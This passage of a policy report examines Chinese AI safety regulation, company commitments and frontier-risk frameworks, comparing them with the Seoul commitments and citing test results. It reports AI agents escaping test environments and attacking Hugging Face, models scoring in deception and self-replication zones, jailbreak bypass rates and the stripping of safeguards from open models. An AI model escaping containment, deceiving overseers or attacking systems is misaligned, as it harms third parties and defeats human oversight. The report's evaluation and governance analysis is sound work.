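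This is reasonable for everyday regulation, because regulators should inspect an AI tutor that misleads 100 million schoolchildren but usually don't need to inspect a little-used model. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack instead depends only on what a model can do, which the company can test before anyone outside uses the model.

TC260 could get much closer to such a threshold with a small amendment. It could put any model with the highest score for intelligence, or for a particular dangerous ability, in the top grade, and ban anyone from publishing the weights of models in that grade. It would still have to specify a test for the score.

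Wen's interviewer said that the 2026 edition "draws red lines" for open models by prohibiting certain conduct in how people download and use them. Such prohibitions give regulators grounds to punish users who misuse a model, but they set no capability level at which a developer must keep the model private. They are also unlikely to deter an attacker who is already breaking criminal law.

### What Chinese standards do with grades

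Grading will have more force once it moves from the framework into a formal standard. After publishing the framework's 2025 edition, TC260 invited experts to help write a national standard on methods for classifying and grading AI applications, according to SESEC. Because the title refers to applications, a grader who followed it literally might not grade downloadable model weights until somebody built a product with them.

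China's first national standards on generative AI security, which the country's standards administration finalized in April 2025, are officially "recommended". But AI Safety in China explains that regulators treat them as requirements, because companies have to submit related documents, including keyword libraries and evaluation datasets, when they register their services. The grading standard could become compulsory in the same way, without any new law.

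Chinese drafters are willing to use numbers in these standards, which set quantitative benchmarks for testing and require developers to fine-tune a model on at least 200 data points for each of 31 security risks. The risks fall into five categories, which include violations of core socialist values, discrimination and commercial misconduct. An early preparatory document also mentioned deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological or chemical weapons, but the drafters removed that reference before the public draft and did not restore it. Catastrophic risks therefore remain in the non-binding framework but not in the text that companies have to follow. This is probably the best available evidence of what happens to such language when Chinese regulation is drafted, though it predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments.

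Four other documents deal with grades, tests or controls for particular matters.

| Document | Legal force | Closest it comes to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 emergency-response guide, September 2025 | Practice guidelines | Brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Policy guidance from regulators | "Operational loss of control" |
| Industry ministry benchmark, July 2026 | A test, still under construction | Resistance to jailbreaks |
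| Agent risk framework in the 2026 edition, September 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Part of a framework that warns of losing control of agents |

TC260 released the emergency-response guide on September 22, 2025, a week after the second edition of the framework. The guide has its own four-tier severity scale, which assesses harm after an incident instead of risk before one, so a system with a low risk grade can still cause an incident in the top tier. Companies grade an incident by the importance of the affected services or data, the business they have lost and the harm to society. The top tier, "especially major", covers events such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is "major", and the two lower tiers are "significant" and "general".

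The guide asks companies to prepare response teams, run drills, monitor their models in real time, contain incidents by suspending the service or retraining the model, and audit what went wrong. Companies also have to notify regulators of significant incidents. AI Safety in China notes that the guide does not mention loss of control and hardly touches on dangerous misuse, but that its reporting channels could eventually handle more serious risks.

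The guide covers three types of incident: harmful content, data security breaches, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. If a chatbot teaches a user how to hack, that counts as a content incident. An attack by the model in the worked example would not fit neatly into any of the three types, because the model itself would be hacking a third party. If the model were running on a stranger's computer, there would also be no service to suspend.

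The guidelines that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 do address AI agents. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translates their form as "implementation opinions", which direct officials and companies but rank below regulations. The guidelines define agents by their capacity to perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks autonomously, and their stated purpose is to promote standardized use and innovation. According to The Straits Times, they direct developers to get better at discovering, interrupting and blocking improper behavior by agents and at recovering from it. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, next to data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. In this context, the phrase seems to mean an agent that malfunctions at work, for instance by deleting a customer's files. A company would need the same controls, among others, against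 a more dangerous agent.

TC260 has been preparing more detailed rules for agents. In spring 2026 it published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them as priorities for the next one to two years. The planned standards cover subjects such as security testing, cooperation between agents and the classification of agent applications. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the report as mainly concerned with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use, although the report also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

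The 2026 edition of the framework keeps this practical emphasis. Its section on agents covers stolen or excessive permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. These are ordinary engineering failures, but excessive permissions and faulty planning could also lead an agent to attack a real network. The principle on loss of control now singles out agents' behavior as a prominent risk. The new appendix on managing agents, like the rest of the framework, is voluntary.

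In July 2026 a research center under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to help develop a safety benchmark for generative AI, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2025 generative AI standards, so the center has probably borrowed the list. If so, a model could get an excellent score without being tested for its ability to help make a pathogen or copy itself to another computer. The benchmark will also test whether users can trick a model into dropping its safeguards, which is useful for a service that a company runs but much less useful for a model whose safeguards users can delete.

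The strictest review requirement in this period came from outside TC260. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions finalized measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review the ethics of AI projects before work begins. Certain high-risk projects also need review by outside experts. The final text dropped a clause that had asked for committees only "where conditions permit". Under these measures, a project's category triggers a duty before the system exists, which is not yet true of the five-level grading. But reviewers assess a project from its description, and they may not be able to tell from a plan to train a better coding model that the result will be good at breaking into networks.

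### Whether a law would give grades legal effect

China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans included a draft being prepared for the national legislature, but the 2025 plan referred only to advancing legislative work for AI's healthy development. Zhang Linghan, who led the writing of one expert draft, argued that the government still aimed to pass a comprehensive law but now planned to update existing laws and pass small, targeted rules first.

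The October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law fits her account. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. The article appears in the chapter on support and promotion and, according to AI Safety in China, creates no binding obligations for developers. A regulator could cite it as a reason to develop grading, but couldn't use it to punish a company for ignoring a grade.

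Signals since then have conflicted. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe". In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Research is an early stage, so a foreign audience has reason to want more before counting on a Chinese law.

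Legal scholars have gone further than the government by drafting model AI laws. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law had each written one before a Nanjing University group added a third in April 2026. Concordia AI's October 15, 2026 newsletter also covered draft AI laws by experts. None of these texts has official standing, though officials may borrow from them.

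The 13-page Nanjing draft shows how a law might treat risk levels. It has two main tiers. The prohibited tier covers uses such as terrorism, harm to national security and large-scale unlawful surveillance. The high-risk tier covers activities that affect life or major property, uses in fields such as critical infrastructure and health care, and systems whose capabilities, such as social mobilization or cross-border diffusion, could trigger systemic risk. Because it mentions capabilities, the draft is closer to a threshold than TC260's scheme, but the capabilities that AI Safety in China lists from it do not include cyberattack or weapons design. The ban on terrorist use would apply to a person who used the model in the worked example for terrorism. The laboratory that published the model would not be covered unless the release itself counted as a high-risk activity.

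The draft would not directly give TC260's five levels legal force, but it leaves details to later regulations, one of which could adopt the national grading standard and attach duties to each level. Chen Kun, the draft's lead author, has also proposed a separate statute on risk regulation, where such duties would fit naturally. A provision in that statute banning the release of any system in the top grade would do more to create a Chinese limit on catastrophic risk than another edition of the framework.

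Even that sentence might not cover the models that worry foreign governments most. In an article in *Science* that AI Safety in China summarized, Zhang, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and co-authors from companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek explain that Chinese rules focus on providers of AI services and exempt scientific research and the open-source release of models. A laboratory that publishes weights but runs no service could therefore remain outside the law, however high the risk grade. They acknowledge that misuse of open models could pose "extreme risks" and suggest a more cautious approach to the most advanced ones. Zhang and He Jiaxin had earlier proposed that developers earn the exemption by, among other things, publishing risk assessments and not making money from the model. Legislators could add a maximum risk grade to those conditions, so that a laboratory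 would need to have its model graded before releasing the weights.

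## The AI Safety Commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies

In areas Chinese law does not cover, AI developers are constrained mainly by their own voluntary commitments. The broadest set is the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which 17 Chinese companies endorsed on December 24, 2024. The alliance works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. The commitments are not legally binding, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), they were the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

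### Who signed

*Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the English text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, lists the signatories. Four are start-ups that build language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. The large technology companies are Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business. The rest are the older AI specialists iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is not on the list. The list's heading describes these as the first companies to sign, so others may have joined later.

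The AIIA's pledges carry more weight than an ordinary trade association's because the industry ministry guides it. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote a joint pledge on industry self-discipline, and these became the basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed the commitments in 2024 could therefore reasonably expect some of the text to become law.

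The precedent may not carry over to catastrophic risk, though. Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes shape what people see and believe, which Chinese regulators already cared about a great deal. Visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai found that the authorities still concentrate on information security and content and pay less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

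CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to send details by March 15, 2025 of how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which set risk thresholds.

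### The Chinese and Seoul texts compared

Seven months before the Chinese companies signed, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Of the 16 original signatories, only Zhipu was Chinese. The organizers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer. On February 7, 2025, just before the next summit in Paris, the British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list, as MLex (2025) reported. All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments also signed the AIIA's.

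The Seoul commitments have an opening promise to publish a safety framework and eight numbered clauses, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. The Chinese text has six articles.

| Seoul commitment | Closest promise in the Chinese text of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Opening: publish a framework on severe risks by the Paris summit | None |
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Articles I and II: manage risks throughout a model's life; red-team it before release or update |
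| II. Set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them | Article I: define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Article I: outline how the company identifies and reduces risks |
| IV. Set out what the company will do at a threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model | None |
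| V. Keep improving the methods behind clauses I to IV | Article VI: research frontier safety and share the findings |
| VI. Assign responsibility and resources inside the company | Article I: appoint a safety leader and specialist teams |
| VII. Report publicly on progress, and share more with trusted bodies such as the home government | Article V: disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
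| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks | None, though the preamble accepts oversight by "all stakeholders" |

The overlap is considerable, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, since some of the wording is identical. The Chinese companies also made promises that the Seoul signatories did not. Article III commits them to protecting training data against poisoning and encrypting their customers' data. Article IV covers regular penetration tests of their own infrastructure and an incident response plan. Article I calls for "appropriate" safety measures for open-source model releases, which the Seoul clauses don't address. A foreign government worried about Chinese open-weight models might welcome that provision, but it would have to ask each company what it considered appropriate.

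The two texts also set different priorities for testing. Companies that signed at Seoul promised to red-team their models for "severe and novel threats". Article II of the Chinese text gives priority to a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to its performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law. A developer could satisfy this article by thoroughly testing a model for bad medical advice, without testing whether it could help somebody make a pathogen.

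### Baselines and thresholds

Only the phrase about baselines comes close to a threshold, and it appears once, in article I, without a definition. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes the phrase as the Chinese counterpart to a company's risk tolerance. The next row covers how companies make their tolerance measurable, and the entry for the Chinese signatories is "Not Applicable".

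The English word "realistic" is also rather generous. The Chinese text that CAICT issued in 2025 retains this promise and has companies set baselines "that meet actual needs" (符合实际需求). Each company presumably decides what its needs are. A baseline is normally a minimum standard, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter must block, whereas the thresholds in the Seoul text mark the most risk that a company will accept.

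A company could turn its baseline into a threshold. The American developer xAI has promised that its models will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, according to a table the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025. DeepSeek could comply with article I by adopting the same figure as its baseline. It could also comply by choosing 10 in 20, or by setting a baseline for rude language and none for biology. xAI's figure is not a full threshold, because the company has not tied it to any particular safeguard.

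The Seoul text fills most of these gaps. Signatories must check whether a model has breached a threshold, monitor how close it is to doing so, explain how they chose the threshold, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Under Clause IV, a company may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model. The Chinese text has no such requirement to stop, so it sets no threshold by the definition used for the other documents.

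Singer suggests that the drafters left out red lines because they look restrictive, and Beijing wants to show that it welcomes AI after its crackdown on technology companies in the COVID years. That is plausible, but Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all accepted thresholds at Seoul, and nothing suggests that Beijing tried to stop them. Beijing may not object to thresholds that Chinese companies set for themselves, but be unwilling to sponsor them.

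The Seoul text would let Beijing help write the thresholds. Companies are to define them with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, and to align them with international agreements that those governments have joined. If Z.ai published a threshold after consulting the industry ministry, foreign governments would learn something about which limits Chinese officials can accept.

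Western companies have meanwhile made it easier for Beijing to refuse the halt. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One of its reviewers objected that this approach encourages a race to the bottom. OpenAI did pause some work on Astra a few weeks later, so these companies' remaining promises still have some effect. But a Chinese negotiator asked by the West to accept clause IV could fairly reply that its first signatories were backing away from it.

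### The longer text of July 2025

On July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference, Yu Xiaohui, head of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, presented an expanded version of the commitments with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another research institute. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) carries the name of CnAISDA, the association that represents China in AI safety circles abroad, but CAICT led the work.

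A new article VII commits companies to joining international dialogues on AI safety, sharing their experience of assessing and preventing risks, and helping to close the gap in AI skills between countries. The rewritten article VI commits them to studying how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to preventing its abuse in high-risk scenarios. This could cover CBRN misuse and cyberattacks, though the article mentions neither.

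The 2025 text also drops a promise from the 2024 version of article VI to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in embodied intelligence (AI that operates robots and other machines). That promise was the closest the commitments came to addressing loss of control. AI Frontiers described the new version as putting marginally more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, which is right about misuse, but the emphasis on loss of control decreased. The phrase about baselines is unchanged.

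The Chinese and English versions of the 2025 text address slightly different readers. The Chinese preamble describes self-discipline as key to winning "the trust of society" (社会信任), while the English one describes it as critical for gaining the trust of "the international community". CAICT's release says that foreign participants at the conference praised China's work on voluntary commitments. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mentioned the commitments alongside TC260's framework, according to China Daily (2026).

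### Whether DeepSeek stayed out of a second round

Observers disagree about what the companies did that month. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments, which would suggest that some signatories were losing interest. The contrary account is that there was no second round, only an AIIA plan for its follow-up work, which companies had not signed because the tasks lay in the future. DeepSeek and other large signatories had also just posted disclosures on CAICT's website in July 2025 about how they had carried out the original commitments.

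CAICT's release fits the second account better. Research institutions launched the expanded text, and no list of companies follows it. CAICT said it would next work with the signatories through disclosures, testing and verification, which sounds like a continuing program for the companies that had signed in 2024. The Future of Life Institute confusingly credits DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba with the July 2025 text but dates their signatures to 2024.

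DeepSeek's absence is therefore poor evidence that it was backing away. But if no one collected signatures in July 2025, no company has formally accepted the stronger article on misuse, because the 17 companies signed the 2024 version, which does not contain it.

The disclosures show that the companies were willing to answer to CAICT in public, which the 2024 text alone could not show. But the companies were describing their own work. The disclosures could become much more informative if CAICT does the testing and verification it has promised, particularly if it publishes the results with the companies' names.

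### Which signatories have published a framework

Outsiders can most easily check the promise made at Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks at nine companies, including three of the 17 Chinese signatories, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. None of the three had one.

| Company | Signed the Seoul text | Published framework |
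|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes, May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yes, February 2025 | None by summer 2025 |
| 01.AI | Yes, February 2025 | None by summer 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No | None by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | No | None by June 2026 |

The entries for MiniMax and 01.AI rest on AI Frontiers' finding that no Chinese company had fulfilled its Seoul promises, and may be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's records on Z.ai conflict. Two of its tables from November 2025 show no framework, but its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists one as published, with implementation in progress. The institute changed that entry to "not published" in its 2026 index and urged Z.ai to publish a framework, so the earlier entry was probably a mistake. By June 2026 Z.ai was about 16 months late in publishing one.

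The Chinese commitments do not require a framework, so DeepSeek and Alibaba have not broken them by failing to publish one. The French company Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, had not published a framework either.

The Chinese companies have done better on their promises about organization and disclosure. The institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for their dedicated safety teams, which article I requires. They found that Alibaba disclosed its models' undesirable tendencies more openly than its Chinese peers, in the spirit of article V. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. But Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- overall, and DeepSeek received an F. All three failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities.

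Z.ai is the most puzzling case. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. No one in the leadership of the other eight companies signed it. Yet Z.ai has never published the point at which it would stop work on a model of its own, a commitment that could one day delay a product and so is harder to make than signing an open letter. The institute's reviewers described Z.ai's reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

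The Asia Society account of the 2026 conference supports Sheehan's view that Chinese laboratories approach safety mainly as compliance. Several attendees argued that American limits on computing power made the problem worse by leaving Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. That may help to explain thin evaluations, but it is a weaker excuse for not having a framework, because writing down a risk threshold takes hardly any computing power.

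In 2026, Z.ai and MiniMax prepared to sell shares to the public, and their listing documents gave a new view of how they describe AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*. Investors can usually sue over false statements in such documents, so a safety promise made there would be a stronger signal than one made to an industry alliance. In October, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. Two weeks later, it reported that Moonshot, which was not among the 17 signatories, had limited the cyberattack abilities of its Kimi model.

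### How CAICT ranks and tests the risks

CAICT's own research may partly explain why it has not pressed companies for thresholds. The medium-to-low priority for loss of control mentioned earlier comes from its 58-page report of November 24, 2025, which Concordia AI summarized. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. It gave top priority to severe, likely risks that current systems already display. Data leaks from chatbots used in certain industries ranked as medium, since they are common but do limited damage.

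Loss of control and AI self-awareness scored very high on severity but low on the other two criteria, so they ranked near the bottom. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for them. The report did not discuss CBRN misuse, although Yu had publicly stressed its importance.

This way of ranking makes sense for deciding where inspectors should spend their time this year, but it is less suitable for deciding which limits to write down, because a threshold is meant for a danger that has not arrived yet. A promise to stop when a model resists shutdown would barely restrict Chinese companies for now if loss of control is as remote as CAICT believed, and it would already be in place if CAICT was wrong. The report also predates the incidents of summer 2026, and CAICT might judge the likelihood differently today.

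CAICT takes cyberattack more seriously. According to ChinAI, it tested 15 open-source coding models for security: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. All three developers had signed the commitments. The testers rated one model a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high.

In one set of tests, people without expertise who asked the models to write attack code got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. When testers gave the models existing code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted in 53.7% of cases.

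A threshold needs numbers like these. CAICT had a test, a scale and a top grade, and it placed two models in that grade. But the commitments do not oblige a developer to withdraw or delay a model with a high-risk grade, and CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, so customers could not avoid the worst ones.

Refusal rates are also the wrong measure for open models, because users can remove the refusals. A limit for such models would have to depend on how much damage the code could do with the refusals removed.

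Other tests address the older concern with content. CAICT and Ant Group, a signatory, examined DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. CAICT's published results for 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models.

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of AIIA commitments on the safety of AI agents. On February 10, CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which for the first time includes loss of control, deception, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. The first results of the year covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

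The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. CAICT invited companies to register their models for evaluation in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicize the results. Registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad grade can keep its model out.

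## The numerical red and yellow lines of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

CAICT can rate a model as high risk, but the rating has no consequences for the model. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tried to fill this gap with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published alongside the World AI Conference. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones and recommends an action for each.

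Neither organization is a regulator. AI Frontiers describes Shanghai AI Laboratory as a key state-backed lab, and its representatives helped CAICT present the commitments that month. Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise and also tests models for paying developers. Foreign experts can therefore discuss the lines with the people who drew them without negotiating with the Chinese state, and Beijing can see how the idea is received before deciding whether to adopt it. But foreign governments can't treat the lines as a promise from anyone with the authority to keep it.

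### Lines and zones

A red line in the framework is an outcome that the laboratory and Concordia AI consider unacceptable. A yellow line is an early-warning indicator that a developer should strengthen its safeguards before the model approaches the red line. The framework, now in version 2.0, has red lines for cyberattack, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. The laboratory bases the scheme on what it calls the AI-45° Law, the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees.

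In November 2026, Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a companion for open-weight models. It keeps the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but changes what a developer should do in each zone.

| Zone | General framework | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights with documentation, and monitor the effects |
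| Yellow | Add safeguards and obtain authorization | Release in stages, or give access only to vetted researchers, approved users or customers of an online service |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

These rules set thresholds in the full sense because each pairs a condition with a consequence. TC260's five grades attach no consequences. The open-weight red zone is weaker than it looks, though, because it suspends only the release, so a laboratory could keep training the model and using it internally. A rule about release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face during a security test.

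The numbers come from tests that show how close a model is to a red or yellow line. To interpret the scores, the framework considers where people will use the model (the deployment environment), who or what might cause harm with it (the threat source), and which of its abilities would make the harm possible (the enabling capability). Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, how well society can withstand and recover from the harm (societal resilience). A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb.

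The framework gives no formula for that comparison. Developers are to make a "holistic judgment" instead of applying a separate test to each factor, so two honest evaluators with the same scores could still put a model in different zones. TC260's grades have the same weakness, but it is less severe here because the framework at least attaches an action to the result.

Resilience is especially awkward to include in an international limit. A country where DNA suppliers screen every order can tolerate a more knowledgeable model than a country where they don't. Tse and colleagues accept this and conclude that the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. That works for a service a company can switch off country by country, but a published model reaches every society at once, including the least prepared. The framework does not specify which society's resilience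 the developer should use in that case.

### Why the lines should be lower for open models

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should cross a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Once the weights are published, the developer loses the operator's controls that would have reduced some of the risk.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sort potential misusers of a model by their resources, from ordinary users who copy published tricks to well-funded organizations with computing power comparable to the developer's. Retraining a very large frontier model still takes money and expertise, which limits who can do it. But one professional team can strip out the safeguards and post the modified model, and then anybody with suitable hardware can run it.

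Asking a model questions and reading its answers shows only the minimum it could do, so a developer has to test what a capable attacker could get out of it, which can be much more than it does as released. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI want developers to attack their own models before release by retraining them for harmful tasks and editing their weights.

Safeguards trained into the model rarely survive such treatment. Tse and colleagues cite research in which as few as ten unrelated training examples undid advanced methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Filtering hazardous material out of the original training data works better. Models trained on filtered data resisted malicious retraining far more strongly, without getting worse at unrelated tasks. This supports TC260's long-standing rule on excluding weapons data more than the rule's critics might expect, although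 the gap over retrieved documents remains.

The higher standard matters for diplomacy because Chinese developers rely on open release more than their leading American rivals do. A rule under which open models reach the red line first would burden Chinese companies more than OpenAI or Anthropic. By endorsing such a rule, Beijing would therefore signal more commitment than by promising to halt at a capability only American laboratories are close to.

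But the framework also asks developers to measure marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, while one well below them needs only light checks. Chinese models have mostly been behind, so the light checks would often apply. The baseline also rises every time an American company releases a stronger model, so a capability that was alarming one year may count as adding little risk the next. Tse and colleagues recognize that small increases can add up over successive releases and recommend periodic reviews of the total, but they don't say how large a total would be too much.

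### A worked example: help with biological weapons

Biology shows how a developer would get from a danger to a zone, and where judgment comes in.

The threat is a person with little training who downloads a model to help them make a pathogen. Beginners usually get stuck because their experiments fail and they can't work out why. Tse and colleagues call the ability to diagnose such failures a bottleneck capability, because whether the harm can happen largely depends on it.

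This threat is familiar in the West. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading American developers, describes a growing consensus on a "non-expert uplift" threshold. A model crosses this threshold when its specialized knowledge, troubleshooting or instructions meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers need.

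Concordia AI tested models from 15 developers for its first monitoring report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, and summarized the results in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench CloningScenarios | Working through cloning experiments | Two models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat human experts |
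| LAB-Bench SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, human experts 79 |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20% |

Suppose a laboratory set its yellow line at the score of human experts on each test. A model that matched the best results on troubleshooting and sequences would cross the line on troubleshooting but fall 7.5 points short on sequences. If troubleshooting is the bottleneck, that one crossing puts the model in the yellow zone, even though an average of the two scores might leave it in the green zone.

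A company that runs its model as a service can cite a high refusal score to argue that its safeguards keep a yellow-zone model tolerable. Refusals hardly count for a downloadable model. Under the open-weight rules, its developer should withhold the weights for now and offer supervised access.

None of these scores could show that a model had crossed the red line, because beating experts on a written test doesn't prove that a beginner could use the model to produce a pathogen. An experiment in which novices attempt harmless but comparable laboratory work, some with the model and some without it, would give more direct evidence. Such trials are slow and expensive, but a developer that skips them will have a much better idea of whether it has crossed the yellow line than of how far it is from the red one.

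### What the laboratory found when it applied the lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu et al., 2025) with the first version of the framework. The study tested recent leading models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

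No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most models stayed in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, but certain reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they influenced people effectively. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and they called for more detailed threat modeling. The worked example raises the same difficulty.

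These results are out of date. In the July 2025 study, no model reached the yellow line for cyberattack. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold. The two organizations define their thresholds differently, so a result on one scale does not translate to the other, but a government that relied on the July 2025 findings would have badly underestimated the danger.

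The laboratory's February 2026 update, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five areas: cyberattack, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The researchers built more complex cyberattack scenarios and measured how well language models persuade one another. They also examined "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it expands its own memory and collection of tools. This is a concrete, testable version of the worry about self-improvement that TC260 expressed in its 2026 preface. The researchers also tested countermeasures for the risks they found.

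The five areas do not include biological or chemical risks. This gap is unfortunate for promoting the thresholds abroad, because Western companies' thresholds have converged most on biology. Concordia AI has continued testing both risks, so the laboratory's gap is not shared by the whole Chinese safety community.

The laboratory is fairly open about its methods. AI45Lab's *Publications* page offers the framework, the technical report and a newer safety report with interactive charts and a table of models' results. A foreign institute could use these to examine how the laboratory reached its conclusions, which it could not do with the grades that CAICT publishes without names.

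### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

A single study goes out of date quickly, so Concordia AI set up the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to follow models over time. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform scores each model's dangerous capabilities and safety, and gives it a risk index for each domain.

In the first report, the highest risk index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Results differed widely between companies. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the three misuse domains, while the loss-of-control index for xAI's Grok rose sharply. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally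 safe.

Cyberattack scores rose fastest. The best result on one test of exploiting software vulnerabilities went from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. Models did poorly on honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early warning for loss of control. Only four scored above 80 on an honesty test, and 30% scored below 50.

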